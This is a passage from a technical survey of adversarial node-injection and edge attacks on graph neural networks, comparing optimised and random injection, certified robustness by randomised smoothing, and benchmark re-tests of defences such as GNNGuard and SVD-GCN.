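$$\min_{G'}\ \left|\{i\in T : M(G')_i=y_i\}\right| \quad\text{subject to}\quad N_I\le b,\quad \deg(v)\le d,\quad \lVert F_I\rVert\le\Delta_F$$

Here $M(G')_i$ is the model's prediction for node $i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. The number of injected nodes, $N_I$, can't exceed $b$, and each injected node $v$ can have at most $d$ edges. The last condition limits the size of the injected features $F_I$.

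This version covers evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker has to predict the result of training on $G'$ and can also choose the new nodes' labels.

An attacker can't feasibly try every way of injecting even one node. A node with five edges can attach to Cora's 2,708 papers in about $1.2\times10^{15}$ ways, and the most harmful features depend on which papers it attaches to. An edge is also either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust it in small steps, as training adjusts a neural network's weights.

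A white-box attacker knows the model's weights. A black-box attacker, who doesn't know them, has to learn from the model's outputs or practise on a substitute, called a surrogate model, and hope the attack also works on the real one.

### How attackers choose edges, labels and features

In NIPA, an attack by Sun and colleagues, a learning agent chooses edges and labels by trial and error. The agent repeatedly picks an injected node, links it to another node and sets its label. It earns a reward of $+1$ if a GCN retrained on the new graph makes more errors on validation nodes, and $-1$ otherwise. It stops when it has used up the edge budget. The agent does not choose the features, which are the same noisy averages as in the random baseline.

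TDGIA, the attack of Zou and colleagues, is a black-box evasion attack that chooses the edges first and then the features. It scores how vulnerable each target $v$ is by

$$\lambda_v=\frac{k_1}{\sqrt{\deg(v)\,d}}+\frac{k_2}{\deg(v)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fixed numbers. The first term follows the weight that a GCN would give to a new neighbour with $d$ edges, and the second follows the weight in a plain average. Targets with few neighbours therefore score highest. The attack adds nodes in batches and lowers the score of any target whose original prediction has become less likely on the surrogate, so later edges tend to go to targets that the earlier ones have not yet flipped.

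To choose the features, TDGIA minimises the average over all targets of

$$\max(r+\ln p_v,\,0)^2$$

where $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the original prediction and $r$ is a constant. The expression is zero once $p_v$ falls to $e^{-r}$, so the attack doesn't waste effort on targets that are already lost.

Zou and colleagues added 500 nodes with up to 100 edges each to three large graphs and tested the attack on several models that they had not used to design the nodes. Average accuracy, weighted towards the models that held up best, fell from 71.3% to 58.5% on ogbn-arxiv and from 95.6% to 88.1% on Reddit. The injected nodes enlarged ogbn-arxiv by only 0.3% but gave each test paper about one false neighbour on average. On a citation network from a 2020 competition, the attack reduced the accuracy of the 12 best defences by 8.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for the best competing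 attack.

In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) limited the attacker to injecting one node with one edge at test time. They targeted each node in turn, optimizing the injected node's features and edge together to maximize the margin by which a wrong class outscored the correct one. The GCN misclassified 100% of targets on Reddit, 98.6% on ogbn-products and 95.0% on Citeseer. These rates include nodes it already misclassified on the clean graph.

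The Reddit and ogbn-products graphs in this test were small samples, and sampling removed most of the edges. Reddit posts have about 100 neighbours on average in the full graph but 3.7 in the sample. One false neighbour is therefore about 21% of an average neighbourhood in the sample, compared with 1% in the full graph. The attack would probably need more injected nodes on the full graph.

Optimising a new node for every target is slow, so Tao and colleagues also trained a generator, G-NIA, that produces each node about 500 times faster. Nodes designed on a surrogate GCN still gave GAT and APPNP error rates of at least 94.6% on the Reddit and ogbn-products samples. On Citeseer, the error rate rose only from 21.1% to 36.5% for GAT and from 19.9% to 28.9% for APPNP. Citeseer's features record only whether a word is present, which leaves the attacker less freedom than continuous features do.

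Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, present a more recent black-box attack that needs no surrogate. It queries the victim model and rewards a learning agent when the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. The attack targets the model's second most likely class and steers the injected features toward the average features of nodes in that class. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component.

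### Random and optimised nodes at the same budget

The fairest way to measure what optimisation adds is to compare it with random injection in the same experiment. For poisoning, Sun and colleagues gave both kinds of attacker the same number of nodes, the same edge budget and features drawn by the same rule. The table shows the accuracy that a GCN lost, in percentage points:

| Nodes added | Choice of edges and labels | Cora-ML | Citeseer | Pubmed |
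|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 1% | NIPA | 6.4 | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| 10% | Random | 9.7 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 10% | NIPA | 15.6 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

NIPA does about five times as much damage as random injection when the new nodes are 1% of the graph, but only 1.6 to 2.6 times as much at 10%. At 10%, half of the training examples are fake, so even random injection does considerable harm. Most of NIPA's advantage comes from how it chooses edges, since a version with random labels still lowered accuracy by 13.3 to 15.1 points at 10%.

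The difference is much larger under evasion when the attacker also controls the features. The next table gives a GCN's error rates with one injected node. Tao and colleagues attacked groups of three nearby targets. For their random node, they copied a real node's features and linked it to randomly chosen targets or neighbours of targets. Lan and Yuan attacked one target at a time with a single edge.

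| Test | Graph | Clean | Random node | Optimised node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Reddit sample | 3.9% | 5.4% | 92.6% |
| | ogbn-products sample | 16.3% | 21.7% | 95.4% |
| | Citeseer | 19.7% | 16.5% | 63.5% |
| Lan and Yuan | Cora | 19.8% | 23.7% | 63.8% |
| | Citeseer | 31.6% | 37.0% | 74.0% |
| | Cora-ML | 21.5% | 22.8% | 58.9% |
| | Pubmed | 23.7% | 62.8% | 88.8% |

On the datasets other than Pubmed, adding a random node raises the error rate by at most 5.4 percentage points, while adding an optimised node raises it by 37 to 89. A model that passes a test with random noise nodes may therefore have almost no resistance to a deliberate attack.

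Features seem to account for most of this gap. In Lan and Yuan's attack, the injected node's only edge always goes to the target, so the attacker chooses only the node's features. Ju and colleagues likewise found that optimising the features did slightly more damage than optimising the edges.

Pubmed is the exception, because the random node alone raises the error rate by 39 points. In Ju and colleagues' test, three random nodes per target lowered accuracy on the same dataset by only 1.8 points. Lan and Yuan don't describe how they draw the random features. Scale may explain the difference, because Pubmed's word features are small fractions and a random vector of ones would have a far larger norm than any real paper's feature vector.

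### When random injection is nearly as bad

*PEANUT* reports another exception, for an evasion attack with weighted edges. By default the injected nodes have features of zero, and the attacker chooses edge weights that change the model's output as much as possible. For a two-layer GCN without nonlinear functions, the size of the change is

$$\lVert S_vS_v^\top X\Theta\rVert^2$$

where $S_v$ holds the weights of the new edges, $X$ the original features and $\Theta$ the model's weights. The product $S_vS_v^\top$ describes routes that run from one real node through an injected node to another, so all the harm comes from the injected nodes' role as relays.

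The weights that maximise this change follow the dominant eigenvector of a matrix of similarities between the nodes. A black-box attacker can approximate it from the model's outputs after one query. The accuracy losses of a simplified GCN, in percentage points, were:

| Nodes added | Edge weights | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random | 0.9 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| 1% | Chosen | 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
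| 5% | Random | 33.3 | 6.4 | 29.4 |
| 5% | Chosen | 41.6 | 8.9 | 35.5 |
| 10% | Random | 56.4 | 23.9 | 38.5 |
| 10% | Chosen | 58.7 | 30.3 | 42.1 |

Random weights do almost as much harm as chosen ones because the budget is unusually generous. It limits the sum of the squared edge weights to about 1,300 on Cora at 10%. If every edge had a weight of 1, that would allow about one false edge for every two papers. But the attacker can spread the same budget over all 731,000 possible links between the 270 injected nodes and the papers. Each link then has a weight of about 0.04, and each paper receives a total false weight of about 11, compared with about four genuine neighbours. Random weights also benefit from this spreading, though they use the budget less efficiently.

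Rejecting fractional edges would close the loophole, and *PEANUT* recommends filtering inputs for this reason. Models that average over neighbours also resist the default attack much better than models that sum. With 5% added nodes on Cora, GIN, which sums, lost about 50 points, while GraphSAGE, which averages, lost about 3. But GraphSAGE lost about 54 points when the injected nodes had random positive features instead of zeros, so averaging alone is not a reliable defence.

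### Would the injected nodes pass for real ones?

The limits on degree and features are meant to address the objection that someone would notice the injected nodes. The degree limit matters in practice. Most defences in the 2020 competition removed nodes with close to the maximum of 100 edges, so Zou and colleagues gave each injected node at most 88.

Tao and colleagues keep each continuous feature between the lowest and highest values in the real data, but a vector within these limits can still have a combination of values that no real node has. The optimised vectors are probably unusual, because injecting a node with real features does much less damage. Another of their baselines copies the features of a random real node from the class that the model is most likely to confuse with the target's. Its error rate on the Reddit sample was 6.4%, compared with 5.4% for a fully random node and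 92.6% for an optimised one.

A tighter limit on the number of words in an injected paper reduces the damage, though not by much on Citeseer. When Tao and colleagues allowed as many words as the wordiest real paper has, one injected node with one edge caused errors on 95.0% of targets, compared with 87.0% when they allowed only the average number. Lan and Yuan penalise the attacker for exceeding the feature budget but don't prevent it, and their method as described gives words fractional values between 0 and 1, which a real Cora paper can't have.

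Unrealistic features may also explain part of NIPA's success. Tao and colleagues reimplemented NIPA for evasion and found that it did little better than random injection on Citeseer once they converted the features to ordinary presence-or-absence values. With the original continuous features, their code reproduced the published poisoning results, and they attribute NIPA's performance to those features. The comparison between NIPA and its random baseline is still fair because both used the same kind of features, but NIPA's advantage may not hold for fake papers with plausible words.

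Whole-graph statistics may not reveal the attack. After NIPA added 10% more nodes to Cora-ML, the number of triangles rose only from 1,558 to 1,612, and the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly edges are spread over nodes, rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Sun and colleagues take these small changes as a sign that the attack is hard to notice. However, these statistics don't measure the nodes' features, which do reveal the injected nodes.

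Comparing each node with its neighbours is a better test for injected nodes. An injected node usually misleads its target by being different from it, and in a homophilous graph that difference is suspicious. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the attack in 2022 so that, according to *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, the attacker searches for edges and features that both cause errors and keep the injected nodes hard to detect. *PEANUT* reports their finding that matching the homophily around the injected nodes makes them less noticeable while the attack still succeeds.

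*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* tested one of these attacks on a plain GCN. Fifty injected nodes with up to five edges each lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 76.4% on Cora-ML and from 70.0% to 62.9% on Citeseer. That is roughly one extra error for every two false edges on Cora-ML, and somewhat more errors per edge on Citeseer. An attacker who tries to stay hidden can evidently still do real damage, but the experiment didn't include an unconstrained attack, so it doesn't show how much staying hidden reduces the damage.

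In a text-attributed graph, where each node is a document, the attacker also has to write the text of each injected node. The features of the Reddit and ogbn-products graphs are word vectors computed from posts and product descriptions. An attacker can submit text to such a site but not a vector, and there may be no text that produces the vector an optimiser finds. On Citeseer, the attacker could write an abstract containing the chosen words, but would also have to avoid the other words in the 3,703-word vocabulary and make the abstract acceptable to a reader. Tao and colleagues, Zou and colleagues, and Lan and Yuan all optimise feature vectors directly, so the error rates they report probably overstate what an attacker could achieve by posting text.

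### Deleting nodes at random to limit an attack

A certificate can cover injected nodes with any features, so it doesn't depend on defining what a natural node looks like. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* obtains one through randomised smoothing, which classifies nodes in many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote on each node's class. In each copy, every node loses all its edges with probability $p_n$, and every edge disappears with probability $p_e$. The method uses up to 100,000 copies.

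Suppose an attacker adds $\rho$ nodes with at most $\tau$ edges each. In some copies all the false edges disappear, and the model then gives the same vote as it would without the attack. The probability of this is at least

$$\tilde p=\left[p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^\tau\right]^\rho$$

The proof assumes the worst about all the other copies. If the leading class wins a share $p_A$ of the votes on the clean graph and the runner-up wins $p_B$, the attack leaves the leader with at least $\tilde p\,p_A$. The runner-up gets at most $\tilde p\,p_B$ plus every vote from the copies in which a false edge survives, a share of $1-\tilde p$. The leader is therefore certain to win if

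$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1$$

For example, let $p_n=0.9$ and $p_e=0.8$, and let the attacker add ten nodes with five edges each. An injected node loses all its edges at once with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each of its edges survives only if edge deletion spares it (probability 0.2) and the real node at the other end also keeps its edges (probability 0.1). So each edge disappears with probability $1-0.2\times0.1=0.98$, and all five do with probability $0.98^5\approx0.904$. The chance that nothing from this node gets through is

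$$0.9+0.1\times0.904\approx0.9904$$

and for all ten nodes it is $0.9904^{10}\approx0.908$.

If the clean vote is 80% to 15%, the leading class keeps at least $0.908\times80\%\approx73\%$ and the runner-up gets at most $0.908\times15\%+9.2\%\approx23\%$, so no choice of ten such nodes can change the prediction. With the same votes, the certificate holds for up to 51 injected nodes. Even a unanimous vote can't be certified beyond 71 nodes, because $\tilde p$ then drops below one half.

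This works because the method deletes nodes as well as edges. If it deleted only edges, with the same $p_e=0.8$, the probability that all 50 false edges would disappear would be only $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.00001.

In practice the vote shares are estimates from a finite number of copies, so *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* uses a lower limit for $p_A$ and an upper limit for $p_B$. A certificate still has a small chance of being wrong, set at about 1%.

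### What the guarantee costs

Random deletion removes genuine edges along with false ones. In the worked example, an edge between two real nodes survives with probability $0.1\times0.1\times0.2=0.002$. A typical copy of Cora-ML therefore keeps about 17 of its 8,416 edges, so the votes depend almost entirely on each paper's own words.

A model that ignores edges, such as an MLP, has a perfect certificate under evasion without any smoothing, which limits how impressive a certificate can be. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* acknowledges this and reports only settings in which the smoothed model is more accurate than an MLP on the clean graph.

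The table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy, which is the share of test nodes that the model is guaranteed to classify correctly. Each injected node has at most five edges and may have any features. For each measure, the paper reports the best result over the deletion rates tested.

| Setting | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, 3 nodes | Certified, 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Cora-ML | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
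| Evasion | Citeseer | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Poisoning | Cora-ML | 81.9% | 66.6% | 55.4% |
| Poisoning | Citeseer | 71.7% | 53.0% | 42.8% |

A plain GCN in the same paper reaches 81.6% on Cora-ML and 70.0% on Citeseer. The evasion certificate therefore lowers clean accuracy by about eight points on Cora-ML and under three on Citeseer. Its certified accuracy hardly changes between three and ten nodes, as one would expect from a model that barely uses the edges.

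For poisoning, the method trains a separate model on each altered copy, so it uses only 1,000 copies. An injected node that has lost all its edges stays out of training, so its label has no effect either. These results come from a version that excludes a copy's vote on any paper that is isolated in that copy. This keeps clean accuracy high, but the proof then also assumes that an attacker never adds more edges to a paper than the paper already has.

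Certified accuracy is a lower limit and may be far below what a model achieves against any known attack. With 50 injected nodes on Cora-ML, one poisoning version of the smoothed model had a certified accuracy of 2.1%, but its measured accuracy under Chen and colleagues' attack was 76.2%. Another attack may do more damage to a smoothed model, so the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 2.1% to 76.2%.

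### Certifying many predictions together

The certificate in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* checks each prediction separately, as if the attacker could use the entire budget on every target. But an attacker has to choose one altered graph for all the targets. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses this constraint to certify robustness to larger budgets under evasion.

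They start from the paths by which a message from an injected node can reach a target. Suppose $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$. A direct edge carries a message in at most $0.1\times0.2=2\%$ of copies, and a path of two edges does so in at most 0.04%. If a target has $n_1$ direct false edges and $n_2$ two-step paths from injected nodes, the probability that any message gets through is at most

$$1-0.98^{n_1}\times0.9996^{n_2}$$

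The prediction can change only if this reaches half of the leading class's margin in the vote. If the vote is unanimous and the attacker uses only direct edges, reaching that threshold takes 35 edges per target. On Citeseer, 140 injected nodes with four edges each have 560 edges, enough to reach it for 16 targets.

Lai and colleagues calculate the largest number of targets an attacker could threaten in this way. Finding the exact number is too slow, so they solve an easier problem that never underestimates it, which keeps the guarantee valid. The calculation takes about a minute for 140 nodes.

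The next table compares the two approaches on 100 targets that the model already classifies correctly. Each injected node can have up to six edges on Cora-ML and four on Citeseer.

| Dataset | Deletion rates | Certificate | 20 nodes | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.9$ | One at a time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | | Collective | 97.8% | 94.8% | 90.0% | 86.2% |
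| Citeseer | $p_e=0.9$, $p_n=0.8$ | One at a time | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | Collective | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% |

The one-at-a-time certificate drops suddenly to zero when $\tilde p$ falls below one half, which by the formula happens after 118 nodes on Cora-ML and 44 on Citeseer. The collective certificate declines gradually, but it is slightly weaker for small budgets because the easier problem overestimates what the attacker can do. Both certificates apply to the same smoothed model, so a user can take whichever is stronger.

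These percentages don't include the accuracy lost through smoothing, since the targets are all nodes that the smoothed model gets right. The deletion rates are also so high that a typical copy keeps about eight of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges or 15 of Citeseer's 3,668. Lai and colleagues likewise discard settings that are less accurate than an MLP, so the certified model has some advantage over one that ignores edges, but it can't have learned much from an individual paper's neighbours.

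### How certified budgets compare with random noise

On the common scale, certified budgets are well below the strongest random tests. The table gives the average contamination fraction $f$ if every injected edge goes to an original node:

| Test or certificate | Inflation ratio $r$ | Average $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, 10 nodes on Cora-ML | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Lai and colleagues, 140 nodes on Cora-ML | 5.0% | 5% |
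| Lai and colleagues, 140 nodes on Citeseer | 6.6% | 7% |
| Random noise nodes, Sun and colleagues | 10% | about 9% |
| Random spurious edges, Goel and Kanniainen | – | 47% |

On Cora-ML, the evasion certificate in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* covers up to about 101 injected nodes per test node on average, counting test nodes without a certificate as zero. That is only 3.4% of the graph's node count, or an $f$ of about 3%.

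But the same average $f$ is a much easier test when the noise is random, because an attacker can concentrate edges on a few targets and random noise spreads them out. The path formula can estimate how much this matters. Suppose a tester doubles the size of Citeseer with random noise nodes ($r=1$), each attached to four papers. An average paper gains four direct false edges and about 14 two-step paths. With $p_e=0.9$ and $p_n=0.8$, a message gets through in at most

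$$1-0.98^4\times0.9996^{14}\approx8.3\%$$

of copies. The prediction can't change if the leading class is ahead by more than about 17 points. Most confident predictions of the smoothed model should therefore survive random noise at $r=1$ under evasion, even though the worst-case certificate stops far short of that level. The price is the same as before, since each copy also loses 99.6% of the genuine edges.

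## Whether defences hold up when they are tested again

Most GNN defences come without a certificate and are supported by experiments, usually against attacks designed to fool a plain GCN. Two large re-tests have checked such results. In the earlier one, attackers could study each defence, and most defences did little better than a plain GCN. In the later one, attackers usually did not know the defence, and a filter called GNNGuard kept far more predictions correct than undefended models did.

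### How defences try to limit false messages

Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between dissimilar nodes before training. It measures similarity as the number of words two papers share, divided by the number that appear in either. If all words were equally common, two random Cora papers with 20 words each would share no words about 75% of the time, so even a filter that deleted only such pairs would remove most spurious edges. Real papers overlap more often because some words are common. A stricter threshold can remove spurious edges between papers that share a few words, but it also deletes more genuine citations.

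The filter should catch noise nodes with a few random words about as often. Gaussian features could get past a lenient version. If it treats every non-zero entry as a word, the noise node counts as having all 1,433 words, including all 20 of the paper's, and the similarity is 1.4% instead of zero. A noise node made to resemble its neighbours gets past any version. Its own features do little harm at test time because they are close to the genuine ones, but it can relay vectors between unrelated papers, and in the training set it can have a false label.

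ProGNN learns a corrected graph by alternating between training the GNN and adjusting the edge weights. It favours a graph that stays close to the original, has few edges, joins nodes with similar features and lets the GNN classify the labelled nodes correctly. It also favours a graph with low rank, which means that a few broad patterns describe nearly all the edges. Spurious edges and the edges of random noise nodes join nodes with dissimilar features and don't fit these patterns, so ProGNN should reduce their weights. If the noise nodes are in the training set, though, ProGNN also adjusts the graph to fit their false labels. Noise nodes that resemble their neighbours would probably keep their edges.

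SVD-GCN uses only the low-rank idea, replacing the adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its broadest patterns. This removes most scattered random edges. Because the method does not use features, making a noise node resemble its neighbours does not help it get past the defence. But a noise node with a hundred edges forms a broad pattern and may remain in the approximation.

Goel and Kanniainen repair the graph without training a separate model to do it. They reweight the observed edges and also link each node to the few non-neighbours with the most similar features. The weight of a new link is proportional to

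$$K_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\delta_{ij}^2}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}\right)$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors, and $\sigma_i$ is the distance from node $i$ to one of the nodes nearest to it in features. The repair raises a GCN's accuracy on noisy versions of Cora because the new neighbours dilute the effect of spurious edges. It could lower accuracy when the graph contains noise nodes, because it also links each of them to the papers most similar to it. Suppose a noise node is at distance 1 from every paper, while papers are typically 0.7 from their nearest neighbours. Its new links have $K=\exp(-1/0.7)\approx0.24$, not far below the 0.37 for two papers that are 0.7 apart. Goel and Kanniainen tested only noise in the edges.

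GNNGuard reduces the weight of suspicious neighbours inside the model, which is also the aim of the regularised attention for rogue nodes. In every layer it compares the vectors of linked nodes and ignores neighbours that are too dissimilar. It carries part of the previous layer's weights forward to keep training stable. Spurious edges between papers on different subjects should lose most of their influence, and so should noise nodes with random features. A noise node that copies one paper's words would still influence that paper, but it would pass on little from other nodes, because the model also ignores the noise node's dissimilar neighbours. Such a node could still do harm mainly by carrying a false training label.

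Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average with a smooth version of the median. In the earlier worked example, a paper had neighbours with values 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and one noise node with value $-1$ pulled the average below the threshold of 0.5. The median of these four values is 0.7, and it would stay the same if the noise node's value were $-1{,}000$. A second such noise node lowers the median to 0.6, and a third causes an error because half the neighbours are then false. The median therefore works well against noise nodes with extreme features. It has less advantage over the average against spurious edges, because they carry ordinary values. It also doesn't remove noise nodes that resemble their neighbours, since their values lie among the genuine ones, but this matters only when those nodes carry false labels.

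GRAND instead changes how the model is trained. It repeatedly blanks out the features of random nodes, averages the remaining features over neighbourhoods several steps wide, and trains a small network to give consistent predictions across these random versions. The model should learn not to depend on any single neighbour, whether or not that neighbour looks genuine. But averaging this widely also lets one false edge bring in features from a whole region of the graph. Adversarial training, which neither re-test includes, trains the model on graphs that an attack has altered. It should help mainly against similar alterations, so a model trained on altered edges may gain little protection from noise nodes.

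### Attackers who know the defence

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven that cover the main approaches: Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, ProGNN, GNNGuard, Soft-Median-GDC, GRAND and RobustGCN. RobustGCN represents nodes as probability distributions and gives less weight to features with high variance. They tuned each defence, and a plain GCN, to be as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy. They tested on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five data splits each, using attacks before and after training, on single nodes and on the whole test set.

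The adaptive attackers know the data, the model's weights and every part of the defence. Some defences contain steps, such as a hard cut-off, that give an optimiser no indication of which edge to change next. The attacker replaces such a step with a smooth approximation, searches for the most harmful edges, and then tries them on the original defence. The first successful attack on Jaccard-GCN took only about half an hour of work, since an attacker can choose edges that pass its filter.

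Mujkanovic and colleagues took three days to break SVD-GCN. This defence uses a low-rank approximation of the graph, which preserves a new edge only if it fits the graph's existing patterns. They therefore weighted each candidate edge by how well it fits. The successful edges tended to lead to nodes with many neighbours. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%.

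For attacks on the whole test set, they score robustness by the area

$$\int_0^{b_0}\left(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\right)db$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy when the attacker changes a share $b$ of the edges, and $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a model that ignores edges. The area ends at $b_0$, where the two are equal and the user would do as well to discard the graph. This avoids an arbitrary choice of where the noise range should end, and it gives a defence no credit for robustness below the edge-blind baseline.

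The adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average compared with attacks designed on a plain GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and the soft median kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND did better on Citeseer than on Cora-ML, so a defence's ranking on one citation network may not hold on another.

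The strongest attacks against GNNGuard, GRAND and the soft median relied unusually heavily on deleting edges. This makes sense because a filter or a median can limit a false neighbour's influence but can't restore a genuine neighbour that has been removed. Part of the 40% therefore comes from deleted edges, which added noise doesn't cause.

The attack designed for a particular defence did the most damage in 15 of 16 comparisons. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, but one that passes may still be fragile. SVD-GCN would have partly passed the test on the graphs designed for the other models.

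### A larger re-test in 2026

In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-tested six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own on four undefended GNNs and nine defences. They count 453,461 training runs, although the rows of their breakdown add up to about 433,000. They used about four fifths of the runs to choose the models' settings. Each attack adds or deletes one to five edges per target node, and a smaller experiment changes features instead. No test adds nodes, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about noise nodes.

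Ngo and colleagues found many faults in how researchers had tested attacks. The original tests of Nettack, an attack from 2018, used a GCN with fixed settings and were reported without standard deviations. The tests of GOttack, a newer attack, did not vary the data split, and those of PR-BCD, an attack for large graphs, did not compare it with popular attacks such as Nettack. Many papers also copied Nettack's choice of targets: the ten nodes the model classifies with the highest confidence, the ten with the lowest, and 20 random ones. Few of these 40 nodes have many neighbours.

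Correcting the faults changes the results considerably. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, all initially classified correctly, including the ten with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest. Choosing some targets this way lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 27 points on Pubmed. Tuning the attacked model changed success rates by about 5 points on average, but individual changes ranged from a rise of 21 points to a fall of 19. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, and sometimes harder on Pubmed.

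The ranking of the attacks also depends on the graph. Nettack was still the strongest overall on the three homophilous citation networks, but it was the second weakest against undefended models on two web-page networks with low homophily. The simple baseline, which uses no model, either deletes one of the target's edges or links the target to the best-connected node in a random sample. It came last against undefended models on the citation networks. Against defences, however, it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion comparisons and 18 of 45 poisoning comparisons. Attacks optimised on a GCN can therefore be a weak test of a defence.

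Nodes with many edges were much harder to attack. On Cora, three of the strongest attacks changed an average of 88% of predictions for nodes with one edge, 65% for nodes with four and 6% for nodes with 14. The decline was uneven, with a rate of 47% at 12 edges, perhaps because few nodes have that many.

Well-connected nodes seem resilient partly because every target is given the same budget of changes, and one false edge is a smaller share of a larger neighbourhood. When Mujkanovic and colleagues scaled the budget to each node's degree, they found that the number of changes needed to cause an error was usually proportional to the degree. Well-connected nodes can therefore withstand more false edges, but not necessarily a larger share of false edges in their neighbourhoods. Adding edges uniformly at random is closer to the equal-budget case, because every node gains the same number on average.

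### How well the defences did

The next table shows the share of targets misclassified on the citation networks, averaged over the attacks. RUNG and GCORN were too slow to run on Pubmed, so their averages cover only the other two datasets.

| Model | Approach | 1 edge changed | 5 edges changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended models | None | 27.8% | 52.2% |
| GNNGuard | Ignores dissimilar neighbours | 5.5% | 17.6% |
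| RUNG | Robust averaging | 18.8% | 33.2% |
| GARNET | Corrected graph | 18.9% | 45.2% |
| GRAND | Randomness in training | 20.3% | 40.9% |
| GCORN | Constrained weights | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| ElasticGNN | Robust averaging | 23.4% | 43.9% |
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes dissimilar edges | 24.8% | 50.9% |
| RobustGCN | Down-weights uncertain features | 28.8% | 55.6% |

GNNGuard performs far better than the other defences. Jaccard-GCN relies on a similar idea but barely improves on having no defence, possibly because it filters the graph only once, whereas GNNGuard compares nodes again in every layer.

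GNNGuard's figures need some caution, because the test counts only changes to predictions that were correct at the start. A model that ignored all edges would get a perfect score, however inaccurate it was. GNNGuard came close to this on Chameleon, one of the web-page networks, where it deleted every edge and scored zero errors at every budget. Ngo and colleagues include no baseline that ignores edges, so it's unclear from the table how much of GNNGuard's robustness comes from using the graph less.

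The same problem affects their discussion of homophily. The success rate of evasion attacks on GRAND falls from 19.1% to 3.3% on the web-page networks, which means that GRAND changed fewer of its correct predictions, but they describe this as deterioration. GRAND could still have been a poor classifier there before the attack. NoisyGNN, a defence that injects random noise during training, did badly by the same measure, with errors on 57% and 46% of targets on the two networks after one edge change.

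Most of the attacks were also designed without knowledge of the defence. Ngo and colleagues consider this realistic and leave fully adaptive attacks outside their scope. They tried an adaptive version of PR-BCD on only two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and found little difference on average. On RobustGCN with two edge changes on Cora, the adaptive version caused errors on 49% of targets and the ordinary one on 58%. An attacker who knows the defence could still use the ordinary attack, so the adaptive version was probably not as strong as it could have been. Ngo and colleagues did not test whether GNNGuard keeps its lead over the other defences under an adaptive attack.

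### What the re-tests leave out about injected nodes

Mujkanovic and colleagues also change only edges in their main tests. The 2021 Graph Robustness Benchmark includes nodes injected at test time. However, Ngo and colleagues say it mainly covers attacks on the whole test set after training, and Mujkanovic and colleagues note that its attacks are designed on other models and then transferred to the defence. So none of the three measures how well a defence holds up against noise nodes designed to get past it.

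GNNGuard did well in the earlier injection test by Song and colleagues, but the attacks in that test targeted a GCN, so they didn't need to make the injected nodes resemble their neighbours. Attacks that preserve homophily around the injected nodes would be a harder test of any similarity-based filter. None of the three benchmarks covers noise nodes with false labels in the training set either, although an edge filter can't remove the harm such labels do to the shared weights.

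### Recent defences that prune edges

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, delete the edges that most affect a measure of how hard the labels are to learn from the graph:

$$\text{GKC}=\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{N}$$

$H$ is a matrix of similarities between the nodes' feature vectors after one round of averaging, $y$ holds the labels and $N$ is the number of nodes. GKC is low when similar nodes have similar labels. Since most labels are unknown, the method, KCES, uses groups found by clustering instead. It scores each edge by how much GKC changes when that edge is removed, then deletes the edges with the highest scores. KCES took 6.4 seconds on Pubmed, including training, compared with 7,340 seconds for ProGNN.

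The score ignores whether the change is up or down, so a helpful edge can score as high as a harmful one. The theory doesn't settle which to delete. Jia and colleagues prove that the test error after deleting an edge is at most

$$\sqrt{\text{GKC}}+\sqrt{\text{KC}}$$

plus a small term, where KC is the edge's score. This upper limit is highest for the edges that KCES deletes, so it gives no reason to delete them first. The evidence for doing so comes from experiments on attacked graphs, where deleting high-scoring edges worked better than deleting random ones, and deleting low-scoring edges was worst.

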